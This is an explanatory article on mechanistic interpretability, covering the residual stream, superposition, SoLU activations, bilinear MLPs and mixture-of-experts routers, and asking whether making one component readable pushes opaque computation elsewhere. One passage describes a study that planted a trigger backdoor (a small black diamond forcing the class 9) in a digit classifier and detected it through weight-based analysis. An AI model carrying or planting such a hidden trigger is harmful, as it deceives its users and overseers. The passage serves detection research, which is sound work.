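# Where uninterpretable computation goes when one part of a neural network is made interpretable

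## How a transformer divides its work, and three ways opacity can appear elsewhere

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains the behaviour of neural networks by describing the computations inside them. Researchers in the field mostly study transformers, the architecture behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other large language models. Engineers specify how a transformer learns, but training sets its internal numbers, and nobody labels them. Many researchers therefore look for recognisable pieces inside trained networks. Others change the architecture or the training to make one part of the network readable from the start, such as its neurons or the small specialist networks that some models contain.

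A network whose neurons are simple and easy to interpret still has to carry out the difficult steps of predicting text somewhere. It is hard to tell whether those steps moved into a neighbouring component when the neurons were made interpretable, or were there all along, without knowing what each component does.

### From tokens to a score

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score for coming next. A lookup table first turns each input token into a vector, its *embedding*, with hundreds of entries in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. Each layer then computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total at each token position the *residual stream*. They treat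 it as a communication channel, since it does no work of its own and the layers exchange information only through it. To "read" from the stream means to multiply it by a matrix; to "write" means to add something to it. With e for the embedding, a₁ for the output of the first attention layer, m₁ for that of the first MLP layer and so on, the stream at the end is

h = e + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + …

A final matrix, the unembedding, turns h into the scores, called logits. Because the matrix is linear, each candidate word's score splits into the same terms as h, with one contribution from the embedding, one from the first attention layer, and so on. This is why it makes sense to ask what a component adds to a prediction.

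The embedding contributes a prediction based only on the current token. In a model with no layers, the best guess is the token that most often follows the current one. Larger models keep this direct path from embedding to output, and Elhage and colleagues found that it often handles word pairs that no general rule of grammar would predict, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

Attention layers bring in the other tokens. Each layer contains several heads, which work in parallel, and each head copies information from earlier positions to the current one. For the current position i, a head's output is

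Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · W_O W_V xⱼ

where xⱼ is the residual stream at position j and the weights Aᵢⱼ, which are positive and sum to one, say how much the head draws on each position. The weights come from two other matrices, W_Q and W_K, which compare the current position with each candidate. Researchers call this half of the head the *QK circuit*: it settles where the head looks. The product W_O W_V is the *OV circuit* and settles what the head copies from there. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again. The QK circuit matches the second "Aunt" with the first, so that attention lands on the word after it, and the OV circuit carries "Sally" forward to the current position.

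MLP layers (short for multilayer perceptron) work on one position at a time. A first matrix spreads the vector over a larger number of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. A nonlinear function then acts on each neuron separately, and a second matrix writes the result back:

m = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

A common choice for σ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a rough division of labour in which attention routes and combines information across positions, while MLP layers transform features and often retrieve facts.

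Layer normalisation rescales the stream to a standard size before it enters a layer, but adds no term of its own to the sum. Circuit analysts mostly leave it out of their equations because everything in it except the scaling factor can be folded into the neighbouring matrices. The scaling factor, however, depends on the whole vector. Multiplying a vector by a hundredth doesn't change the result of normalising it, so a vector that looks negligible before this step can be full-sized after it.

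### Features and superposition

A *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents, usually as a direction in its activations. The classic example comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". Some neurons are *monosemantic*, meaning they respond to one feature, while others are *polysemantic* and respond to several unrelated ones. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) mentions a neuron that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars and paws, and reports that polysemanticity seems especially severe in language models.

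The leading explanation is *superposition*, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out the smallest case, two features in one dimension. Each feature, f₁ and f₂, independently equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the layer stores only their difference, h = f₁ − f₂. Since h is positive when only the first feature is present and negative when only the second is, ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h) recover the two features. The scheme fails only when both are present and cancel, which has probability p², or one input in ten thousand at p = 0.01. Storing one feature and dropping the other would fail on one input in a hundred.

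Three features fit into a plane in much the same way, with their directions 120 degrees apart. A feature of strength t then reads as t along its own direction and as −t/2 along the other two, and ReLU sets the negative readings to zero. Overlap causes little error as long as features are rare, because they are then seldom active together. If all three are active at equal strength, they add up to zero, and no decoder can distinguish that state from one in which no feature is active.

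Small networks can learn such arrangements without having them built in. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, it represented more of them, using directions that overlapped.

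Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress, and polysemantic neurons do not prove it. If two features each have their own neuron, rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features. The directions remain at right angles, though, so the features do not overlap.

### Why features have a reason to line up with neurons

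That rotation would be harmless in some parts of a transformer and not in others. The choice of coordinates matters for ReLU because it acts on each coordinate separately. ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0), losing half of it. If the same vector is first rotated by 45 degrees to (1.41, 0), ReLU leaves it unchanged, and rotating back recovers (1, −1). A feature that lies along one neuron's axis can pass the nonlinearity, or fall below its threshold, without disturbing the other features. This favors aligning features with neurons during training, but features still overlap where doing so saves enough room. *Toy Models of Superposition* calls coordinates that encourage this alignment a *privileged basis* and mostly reserves the word "neuron" for them.

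The residual stream has no operation of this kind. Layers read from it and write to it through matrices, so one could rotate the entire stream, apply matching rotations to every matrix that touches it, and get a model that behaves identically but has different coordinates. We therefore have no more reason to expect meaning in the stream's 317th entry than in any mixture of entries.

In practice, a transformer can acquire favoured coordinates in its residual stream. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) examined a model with 200 million parameters and a 1,280-dimensional stream. A typical layer had 20 to 60 dimensions with extreme values, which randomly oriented features would not produce. But when the researchers simplified the normalisation step and rotated the model at random, its loss barely changed, and models they trained with random rotations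 built in did as well as the original. So a transformer does not need favoured coordinates, even if it acquires some. The paper tentatively attributes them to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which scales its updates separately for each coordinate. A follow-up post on the forum LessWrong, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, explains why. If the parameters are rotated before training and the rotation is undone afterwards, plain stochastic gradient descent arrives at the same model as it would have without the rotation, but Adam arrives at a different one.

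The residual stream is also crowded. Elhage and colleagues estimated in 2021 that halfway through a 50-layer model, the preceding layers contain a hundred times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Attention heads, like neurons, can each serve several functions. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) cites a head in a four-layer transformer whose function depends on context, and removing such a head disrupts all of its functions at once. An architecture that makes the MLP neurons interpretable does not automatically do the same for the stream or the attention heads, so both are obvious places to search for whatever the neurons no longer contain.

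The standard tool for finding features that do not line up with neurons is the *sparse autoencoder*, a small network trained on the activations of the network being studied. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a much longer list z, whose entries are nearly all zero. Its decoder rebuilds h as a sum of directions from a learned dictionary D, each weighted by one entry of z. Training minimises ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where the first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second favours few and small entries, and λ sets the balance. Researchers then label each entry by looking at the texts on which it is active. Many entries are much more monosemantic than neurons. The part of h that the sum fails to rebuild, h − Dz, is still in the model but is left unexplained, and researchers call it dark matter. Good interpretability scores are also somewhat suspect. Shi and colleagues report a control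 experiment by Korznikov and colleagues in which autoencoders with one part kept at or near its random starting values scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones.

### Two constants and a selector

A toy network shows how little a readable component may explain. The network takes two bits, a and b, and contains two "experts" and a selector. One expert always outputs 0, and the other always outputs 1. The selector picks the second expert if exactly one bit is 1, a condition called exclusive or (XOR).

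| a | b | Selector picks | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | the expert that outputs 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | the expert that outputs 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | the expert that outputs 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | the expert that outputs 0 | 0 |

One word is enough to describe each expert completely and correctly. But reading both experts doesn't narrow down which function the network computes, because they can produce any of the sixteen possible functions from two bits to one (AND, OR, "copy a" and so on), depending on the selector. A reader who knows only the selector and that the experts output different bits can narrow the function to XOR or its negation.

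If we freeze the selector's choice at whatever it picked for one input, the network still gives the right answer for that input. But the explanation we get ("the second expert outputs 1") is useless, even though it is true, because it leaves out why the selector picked that expert. An attention head resembles this toy network, with the OV circuit in place of the experts and the QK circuit in place of the selector. Some methods for tracing computation in language models freeze attention patterns in the same way, so they also leave out how the QK circuit produced those patterns.

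The selector has to be interpreted separately, and XOR makes that slightly harder. The formula ReLU(a + b) − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1) gives the right choice in all four rows, but a single weighted sum with a threshold cannot. If its weights are w₁ and w₂ and its threshold is θ, the first row requires 0 ≤ θ, and the two middle rows require w₁ > θ and w₂ > θ. Then w₁ + w₂ > 2θ ≥ θ, so the selector picks the wrong expert in the last row.

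This matters for mixture-of-experts language models, which replace an MLP layer with many smaller networks and a *router* that chooses among them. The router often computes just one weighted sum per expert. Such a router could use XOR to choose between two experts only if earlier layers had already computed it and written the answer into the residual stream. The router would then look as simple as the experts, but the one hard step would be in an earlier layer that nobody had set out to examine.

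Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, state the general principle that the meaning of a whole follows from the meanings of its parts and how they fit together. They measure the complexity of a model's description as the complexity of its wiring diagram plus that of each component, and they note that splitting components into simpler ones lowers the components' total complexity but raises the wiring diagram's. In the toy network, nearly all the complexity is in the selector rather than the experts. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of readable architectures, notes that models with simplified experts still rely on routing.

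### Moved, left over or missed

Suppose a laboratory trains the toy network with a penalty on complicated experts and ends up with two constants and an opaque selector. Training could have produced this result in several ways.

Without the penalty, the experts might have computed XOR themselves, and the selector might have done very little. The penalty discouraged such experts, so training put XOR into the selector instead. This is *displaced computation*, opaque computation that training puts in one component because of a constraint on another.

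Another possibility is that the selector would have computed XOR even without the penalty. In that case, the experts of an unpenalised network would also have been constants, and the penalty changed nothing. The selector's opacity is then an *unexplained remainder*, computation that was in the model all along and that the method does not cover.

Alternatively, the experts might only appear to be constant. Suppose the first expert outputs 0.01 when exactly one bit is 1 and 0 otherwise, and a later step multiplies the result by 100. A test that rounds to one decimal place would report a constant zero, even though this expert computes the entire function and the selector could send every input to it. Such computation is *hidden by the measure*. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage and colleagues found evidence of something similar in their own SoLU models, where an activation function shrank certain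 features and layer normalisation restored them.

These three cases have different practical consequences. Displacement means that the constraint has moved opacity elsewhere and may have made the model no more readable overall. A remainder means that the work is unfinished. If the measure misses the computation, the reported success is partly an error. Real models can show all three at once. The constraint can also eliminate the computation, leaving a model that predicts worse.

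The main way to tell displacement from a remainder is to compare the model with a *matched baseline*, an ordinary model of similar size and loss examined with the same tools. If the baseline's selector is just as opaque, the constraint did not move opacity there. The losses need to be similar because a model can look simpler just because it is less capable. *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) illustrates this kind of comparison, using an architecture in which layers draw on a weighted mix of earlier outputs instead of the plain running sum, so researchers can inspect the weights. The researchers disabled parts of this routing in the same way in two models of 0.6 billion parameters. One was an ordinary model with mixing weights added from a fixed schedule, which did not respond to the text. The other had learned its mixing weights in training, and only this model had distinct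 pathways, including one from the embeddings to the early MLP layers. This suggests that making the weights visible is not enough to produce a structure to interpret. However, the two models came from different training runs, so learned routing is not the only difference between them.

A baseline is of little use unless we measure every component with the same tool. To claim that opacity has moved from neurons to attention, for example, we need to measure attention on the same scale in both models. We also need to check the tool against a known answer. Shi and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and colleagues on a transformer trained on chess games, where the true board state is known. The best sparse autoencoders scored 0.48 for coverage of board properties, while simple linear classifiers on the same activations scored 0.98. From the autoencoders alone, we would have concluded that much of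 the board was missing from the model. Linear classifiers can also miss information. In the earlier example of h = f₁ − f₂, no linear readout recovers more than half the variance of either feature, although ReLU recovers almost all of it when the features are rare.

Interventions test whether a component does what its description implies. For the toy network, the decisive test is to replace each expert with the constant that supposedly describes it. The output stays the same if the experts are constants, but if one carries a signal of 0.01 that matters later, the network breaks, which shows that the description was wrong. A signal's size is a poor guide to its importance here. A survey by Shi and colleagues describes an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues that split a language model's representation of a concept into a small component, with 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, and a large remainder.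 Exchanging the small component for that of a second concept put the second concept among the model's top five outputs in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for exchanging the remainder. The models are proprietary, and the survey identified no replication.

If removing a component leaves the output unchanged, that does not show the component was unused, because later components sometimes compensate for the loss (the hydra effect).

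Some methods cannot displace opaque computation because they leave the model's weights unchanged. Sparse autoencoders are one example, and transcoders, which are sparse networks that imitate an MLP layer's computation, are another. Researchers fit both to a model that has already been trained. Any opacity that remains was either in the model before the tool was fitted or lies within the part that the tool's score counts as explained.

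## SoLU: readable neurons and features restored by layer normalisation

In June 2022, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic tried to make a language model's neurons readable by replacing the activation function in its MLP layers with one of their own, the *softmax linear unit* or SoLU. In most of their models, the share of neurons that a person could explain after a minute or two rose from about 35 to about 60 per cent. SoLU alone made the models much weaker, and the researchers recovered the performance by adding a layer normalisation step after it. But that step can also restore the overlapping features that SoLU shrinks.

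### A softmax in place of a sigmoid

The ordinary models in the study used GeLU, a smoothed version of ReLU that is close to x · sigmoid(1.7x). The sigmoid turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so each neuron's output depends only on its own input. SoLU has a softmax in the same place:

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

The softmax factors are positive and sum to one across the layer, so one neuron's factor can be near one only if all the others are near zero, much as active nerve cells in the brain can suppress their neighbours. For example, the inputs (4, 1, 4, 1) become about (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02).

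The exponential also gives large inputs disproportionately more weight than small ones, so a feature concentrated on one neuron comes out stronger than one that spreads the same strength over several. Features in superposition usually spread over several neurons, so Elhage and colleagues expected SoLU to discourage superposition.

SoLU on its own made models perform like ordinary models 30 to 50 per cent smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. The superposition hypothesis predicts such a loss, because a layer can store fewer features if they do not overlap.

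### How normalisation undoes the shrinking

The researchers then put a layer normalisation step between SoLU and the matrix that writes to the residual stream, hoping to correct the scale of the activations and make training easier. At every size from 10 million to 50 billion parameters, the new models matched ordinary models of between 0.95 and 1.05 times their size. Training slowed by less than 1 per cent. Scores on standard tests showed no overall trend, although SoLU seemed better at arithmetic and worse at trivia questions.

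A layer of four neurons can show what the extra layer normalisation step does. Suppose one feature lies along a single neuron's axis and produces the input (4, 0, 0, 0), while another spreads over all four neurons and produces (1, 1, −1, −1). Apart from its learned gain and bias, layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the four values and divides by their standard deviation.

| | Feature on one neuron | Feature spread over four |
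|---|---|---|
| Input | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
| After SoLU | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (0.44, 0.44, −0.06, −0.06) |
| Length after SoLU | 3.79 | 0.63 |
| After normalisation | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
| Length after normalisation | 2 | 2 |

One input is twice as long as the other, and after SoLU it is six times as long. Normalisation then makes the lengths equal, because dividing by the standard deviation makes the four squared values average one and therefore sum to four. In this example, it also returns the spread-out feature to exactly its original form.

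Normalisation makes the first neuron look much less monosemantic. Before normalisation, the neuron responds nearly nine times as strongly to its own feature as to the other (3.79 against 0.44). Afterwards, it responds less than twice as strongly (1.73 against 1).

The same reasoning shows that the softmax denominator has no effect on the rest of the model. Write S for the sum Σⱼ exp(xⱼ). This is a single positive number for the whole layer, so SoLU(x) is the vector with entries xᵢ · exp(xᵢ), divided by S. Normalisation cancels any factor that all the entries share, so

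LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x))

A model that used x · exp(x) in place of SoLU would make the same predictions. The softmax denominator in SoLU changes only the activations between SoLU and the layer normalisation, which is where Elhage and colleagues examined the neurons.

Some competition between features remains after normalisation, because a large activation raises the standard deviation by which all the others are divided. If both features in the example are present, the input is (5, 1, −1, −1) and the final result is about (1.73, −0.57, −0.58, −0.58). The difference between the second and third neurons, which reveals the spread-out feature, has fallen from 2 to about 0.01. Elhage and colleagues suggest that a SoLU layer has two tiers of features, in which those aligned with neurons dominate whenever they are present and the others have a large effect only when the aligned features are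 absent.

### The blinded comparison

To test whether SoLU made neurons easier to interpret, the researchers compared SoLU models with ordinary ones at five sizes, from 1 to 64 layers. They drew 60 neurons at random from each model, and three of the researchers judged the neurons without knowing which model each came from. For one or two minutes per neuron, the evaluator looked at about 20 passages that activated it strongly, then marked it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80 per cent of the strongest activations.

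In the models with 1 to 40 layers, about 35 per cent of ordinary neurons and 60 per cent of SoLU neurons passed. Across these four model sizes, that is a difference of roughly 60 neurons in 240, far more than chance would produce. At 64 layers, 33 per cent of ordinary neurons and 42 per cent of SoLU neurons passed, or about 20 and 25 out of 60, and a difference of five could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues don't know why the benefit shrank. The largest model's neurons may represent concepts too sophisticated to recognise in two minutes, or SoLU may affect training differently in very deep models.

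A 16-layer model trained with the extra normalisation step but without SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary model and the SoLU model. This is only one model and 60 neurons, but it suggests that normalisation accounts for part of the improvement. It is also a reason to doubt that the score measures the absence of superposition, since normalisation raised the score by itself even though it can let overlapping features through.

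Still, the researchers found things in SoLU models that they had not found before. They had made almost no progress with the early MLP layers of ordinary models, but in SoLU models they found three early neurons for the word "die", one each for German, Dutch and Afrikaans. A middle-layer neuron responded to numbers only when they counted people. A neuron in the last layer responded to the token "st" and made "rag" more likely, as in "stragglers".

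In a one-layer model, such readings of a neuron could be checked against its effect on the output because, normalisation aside, each neuron adds a fixed pattern to the scores of the possible next tokens. For example, a neuron that was active on base64, a way of encoding data as strings of letters and digits, raised the scores of random-looking mixed-case tokens and lowered those of common English words. This is better evidence than a list of passages that activate the neuron, because its inputs and its effect on the output support the same explanation.

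### What the strongest examples leave out

Even with blinding, the study judged neurons by their strongest examples, which don't show what causes weaker activations. A neuron that is strongly active on text about music and weakly active on Korean text and legal citations would pass as a music neuron. SoLU makes this problem worse because it pushes spread-out features towards weak activations, which the evaluators did not examine. The evaluators also saw few passages that fitted a rule but left the neuron inactive, so a "music" neuron might respond only to some kinds of music.

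One of the three evaluators was less willing to ignore small activations and passed about 20 per cent of ordinary neurons and 60 per cent of SoLU neurons. The other two passed about 40 and 60 per cent, respectively. SoLU's lead was larger under the stricter standard, but perhaps only because SoLU had already made its own unwanted activations too faint to notice, so the standard penalised only the ordinary models.

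To look at the weaker activations, the researchers collected examples at many strengths, both before and after normalisation. Normalisation can change the order of these examples because it divides the activations at each token by a different number. A weak activation can end up larger than a stronger one if the rest of its layer is weak too. For neurons that had seemed interpretable, the examples after normalisation included many more that did not fit the interpretation, especially among the weak activations.

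One author then more systematically checked a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", particularly in descriptions of body parts. He sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted this pattern. After normalisation, weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text. He tested only one neuron, and the check was informal and unblinded, so his expectations could have influenced the result. The paper acknowledges this but argues that the effect was too striking to be an artefact.

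Elhage and colleagues later added a caveat to the paper. They had hoped that neurons with consistent strong activations would usually be monosemantic in general. Further experiments made them doubt this, especially for models designed to make strong activations consistent, and they now consider the test a poor guide for architectural experiments.

Other researchers had meanwhile built on the SoLU models. *Neuron to Graph* (2023) describes an automated method for explaining neurons, using a six-layer SoLU model with 3,072 neurons per layer as an "ideal test-bed". The method draws on the 20 examples that activate each neuron most strongly, so its explanations may miss the same weak activations. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, says this line of work has explained many more neurons, but that it depends on SoLU models, which remain uncommon, and fails for more complex neurons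 in later layers.

### Mostly hidden by the measure

Of the three possibilities, computation hidden by the measure fits this evidence best. The overlapping features appear to be in the same neurons that the evaluators judged, but active too weakly for the test to detect, and normalisation then amplifies them. The algebra proves that this is possible, and the "left" and "right" neuron suggests that it happens in practice, but neither shows how much of the model's performance depends on such features.

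The comparison with ordinary models was also uneven. For ordinary MLP layers, the evaluators saw the values passed to the next matrix, but for SoLU layers they saw the values before normalisation had enlarged the weak ones. A fairer study would judge both kinds of model on the values passed to the next matrix, and over the full range of activations.

Barez and colleagues instead say that normalisation "displaces" superposition. Training may have moved some features from moderate activations to faint ones, but these features are still in the MLP layer, and normalisation only rescales and shifts them. Elhage and colleagues did not compare the attention heads of SoLU models with those of ordinary models, which would be necessary to show displacement into attention, for example. The 40 per cent of SoLU neurons that failed the test are probably an unexplained remainder, since an even larger share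 failed in the ordinary models.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (Brown, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence about the residual stream. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues connected the early layers of one small model to the later layers of another through a trained linear map. If the early layers provide the information the later layers use, the combined model should still predict well. Early SoLU layers followed by later GeLU layers did worse than the reverse arrangement at every depth they tried. They conjecture that SoLU reduces the capacity of the hidden layers. If so, some features are missing altogether.

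However, this result is hard to interpret because SoLU models were also easier to connect to copies of themselves than GeLU models were, which might account for part of the asymmetry. The models had at most 13 million parameters, so the result may not carry over to larger ones.

### Whether readable neurons always cost something

Elhage and colleagues consider SoLU an improvement overall because it let them understand many more features than before. They also acknowledge that the hidden features are arguably harder to study than those of an ordinary model, and that someone who looked only at the SoLU activations could wrongly believe they had understood everything. How much this matters depends on the purpose. A researcher who wants to know what kinds of features exist benefits from more clear examples, even if the set is incomplete. An auditor who wants to rule out a dangerous feature may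 be better off with a neuron that is visibly polysemantic than with one that only looks simple.

A more pessimistic view is that making a network interpretable always worsens its performance. If a network predicts best with more features than neurons, a network of the same size cannot give every feature its own neuron without predicting worse. A design that appears to avoid this loss probably still has overlapping features somewhere harder to see. SoLU fits this view well, because it performed much worse at first and recovered once layer normalisation let overlapping features through. But normalisation might also have restored performance by making training easier, which was the original reason for adding it, so Elhage and colleagues describe the recovery as circumstantial evidence for superposition.

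Anthropic's later experiments strengthened the pessimistic case. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This constraint rules out superposition, yet individual neurons still responded to several unrelated features.

They explain why with a toy model that has one neuron, which is either on or off. The input contains one of four equally likely features, A, B, C or D, and each is followed by a different token. If the neuron responds only to A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, so its average loss is ¾ · ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron therefore gives a lower loss, even though there is no superposition.

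From this and similar experiments, Bricken and colleagues concluded that architectural changes cannot produce fully monosemantic language models. Their argument depends on the standard training objective, cross-entropy, which rewards narrowing down the next token even if the model remains uncertain. Under a squared-error objective, polysemantic and monosemantic solutions can be equally good. The group instead used sparse autoencoders, which avoid this problem because they minimise squared error.

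None of this establishes a fixed trade-off between readability and performance. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, cites toy models that became less polysemantic when researchers gave each layer more neurons, so readability can require more computation rather than lower performance. It also cites one study in which reducing monosemanticity improved performance and another in which monosemanticity and capacity rose together. The survey calls the matter unsettled. The case for a trade-off is strongest for models of fixed size in which every neuron must have a single meaning.

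### Bilinear layers and other successors

Later designs have mostly dropped that requirement. Barez and colleagues argue that constraining one layer doesn't remove the pressure on the network to compress features. They favour constraints on the whole network, such as setting most of its weights to zero. However, layer normalisation can also rescale signals in those models when researchers prune circuits. They also discuss Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn a separate curve for each connection between neurons. Researchers can plot these curves and sometimes turn them into formulas, but the networks need more computing resources to train, and nobody has convincingly shown that they work at the scale of large language models.

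The most developed alternative for MLP layers makes the layer's arithmetic easier to analyse and leaves its neurons as they are. Many current language models use gated MLP layers, which multiply two linear functions of the input together after passing one of them through a nonlinear function. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, remove the nonlinear function:

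m = P(Wx ⊙ Vx)

Here W, V and P are matrices, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each neuron's value is now a product of two weighted sums, so the layer computes nothing more complicated than weighted products of pairs of inputs. For any output direction u, these weights form a symmetric matrix Q that follows from W, V and P alone, and the layer's output in that direction is

u · m = xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ (qᵢ · x)²

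The qᵢ are the eigenvectors of Q, and the λᵢ are its eigenvalues. Each eigenvector is a pattern in the input, and each term measures how strongly that pattern is present, regardless of sign. Because no term multiplies two different patterns together, researchers can study the patterns one at a time.

A single bilinear neuron can compute the XOR function from the earlier toy network as (a − b)², where a and b are the two bits. The neuron's matrix Q has one nonzero eigenvalue, 2, with eigenvector (1, −1)/√2. Anyone with the weights can see that this neuron detects a difference between the bits, without running it on any examples.

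Trained layers are often simple in the same way. In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, Pearce and colleagues kept only a handful of eigenvectors per digit and lost about 0.01 per cent in accuracy. In a language model trained on children's stories, they found a circuit that makes positive words more likely when a negation such as "not" is combined with a negative sentiment. Two eigenvectors reproduced the activation of the circuit's output feature with a correlation of 0.66. They chose this circuit by hand. But across three language models of up to 335 million parameters, two eigenvectors gave correlations above 0.75 for most features, measured only on inputs where the feature was active.

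These correlations depend heavily on where the features come from. The unembedding provides meaningful output directions in a shallow network, but in a deeper one Pearce and colleagues had to take them from sparse autoencoders. On one layer, training the autoencoder 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, while its reconstruction error hardly changed. A researcher who stopped early would have concluded that the layer was much more complicated. Eigenvectors are also not guaranteed to be monosemantic, particularly if a layer needs many of them.

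Most of the remaining opacity is thus what bilinear layers leave unexplained. These layers make clear how an MLP layer combines directions in the residual stream, but researchers still have to find out what those directions mean, as they do in ordinary models. Pearce and colleagues do not test whether using bilinear layers makes the residual stream or the attention heads harder to interpret.

Bilinear layers appear to reduce performance only slightly. In models with about 30 million parameters, Pearce and colleagues measured a loss of 1.337 for bilinear layers and 1.321 for SwiGLU, the standard gated design, after training on the same amount of data. After the same training time, the losses were almost equal. Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, trained models with 500 million parameters and found that a variant with bilinear layers and modified attention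 needed about 4 per cent more data to match the standard model. Allowing for several caveats, Riggs estimates that the true difference is between 15 per cent worse and 10 per cent better.

Because the analysis uses weights instead of sample texts, it can reveal behaviour that ordinary examples do not trigger. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) trained a bilinear image classifier to recognise digits, then added a backdoor meant to make it classify any image with a small black diamond as a 9. The backdoor worked 96 per cent of the time, but accuracy on normal images did not reveal it. They compared versions of the model from before and after the backdoor was added, using a score that is higher when a method separates the two groups more sharply. Comparing outputs on normal images scored 0.09, while comparing the functions encoded in the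 weights scored 0.24, or 0.43 for the part that recognises nines.

This method requires every step of the network to be a polynomial, which excludes most leading models. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested it on a language model with only two layers, and they give stronger evidence that it detects changes than that it identifies the components responsible. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey of the wider family of techniques, counts only three substantive works on interpretability. Standard layer normalisation is an obstacle to this kind of exact analysis because it divides by a standard deviation, which is not a polynomial operation.

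## Mixture-of-experts models: clearer experts and routers that mix features

Unlike bilinear layers, mixture-of-experts layers divide the MLP into smaller networks, called experts, and run only a few of them for each token. Engineers adopted this design to save computation, but it also raised hopes for interpretability, because a small network that handles only some tokens might have a function that a person can name.

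The evidence so far is mixed. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) found that neurons inside experts are less polysemantic than neurons in ordinary MLP layers, and that a one-sentence description fits most experts. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) found that a typical expert receives a mixture of unrelated features, such as injuries, brand names and electronic components. Both results can be true of the same model only if some of the experts' clarity comes from the router, whose choices are harder to explain.

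### How a token reaches its experts

Let x be the normalised residual stream at one token position, and let E₁ to E_N be the experts, each of which is an MLP. The router is usually a single matrix W with one row per expert. It gives every expert a score, or logit:

s = Wx

The layer then keeps the k experts with the highest scores. If T is the set of those experts, a softmax turns their scores into weights, and the layer's output is the weighted sum of what they compute:

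gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), with i and j in T

y = Σᵢ gᵢ Eᵢ(x), with i in T

For example, if four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1 and k is 2, only the first two run, and their outputs are weighted by 0.73 and 0.27. Some models apply the softmax to all the scores before choosing the top k. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with eight experts per layer and two active, so each token uses 13 billion of the 47 billion parameters. Each router has only 32,768 parameters, while each expert has about 176 million.

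Without further measures, training tends to settle on a few experts. The experts that the router picks early improve faster, so it picks them more often. Developers therefore usually add a load-balancing loss:

L = N Σᵢ fᵢPᵢ

Here fᵢ is the share of selections in a batch that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability that a softmax over all the experts assigns to expert i. With four experts, L is 1 if the selections and probability are spread evenly and 4 if they all go to one expert.

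The next-token prediction loss only partly guides the router. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the derivative of this loss with respect to an unselected expert's score is zero. Training adjusts the weights of the experts that ran, but gets no signal about whether a different set would have done better on the same token.

A linear router can still do more than its size suggests. Adding a third expert lets it replace the XOR selector in the earlier toy network, which no linear router could do with two experts. For example, if t = a + b, the router's scores can be 0, t − 0.5 and 2t − 2.

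| a + b | Scores | Selected expert | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, −0.5, −2 | first, which outputs 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0, 0.5, 0 | second, which outputs 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0, 1.5, 2 | third, which outputs 0 | 0 |

The three experts are constants and their scores are linear, yet the layer computes XOR. The nonlinear step is choosing the highest score, so someone who inspected the experts and the router separately would find nothing complicated in either.

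### Selection in place of compression

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) consider the extreme case of this idea in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*. Suppose an input has *n* possible features, at most *a* of which are ever active together. If a layer has one expert for every set of *a* features, and each expert has a dimension for each of its features, no features need to overlap. The router only has to select an expert whose set includes the active features, which Chaudhari and colleagues describe as trading compression for selection. A linear router can do this by scoring each expert on the total strength of the features in its set.

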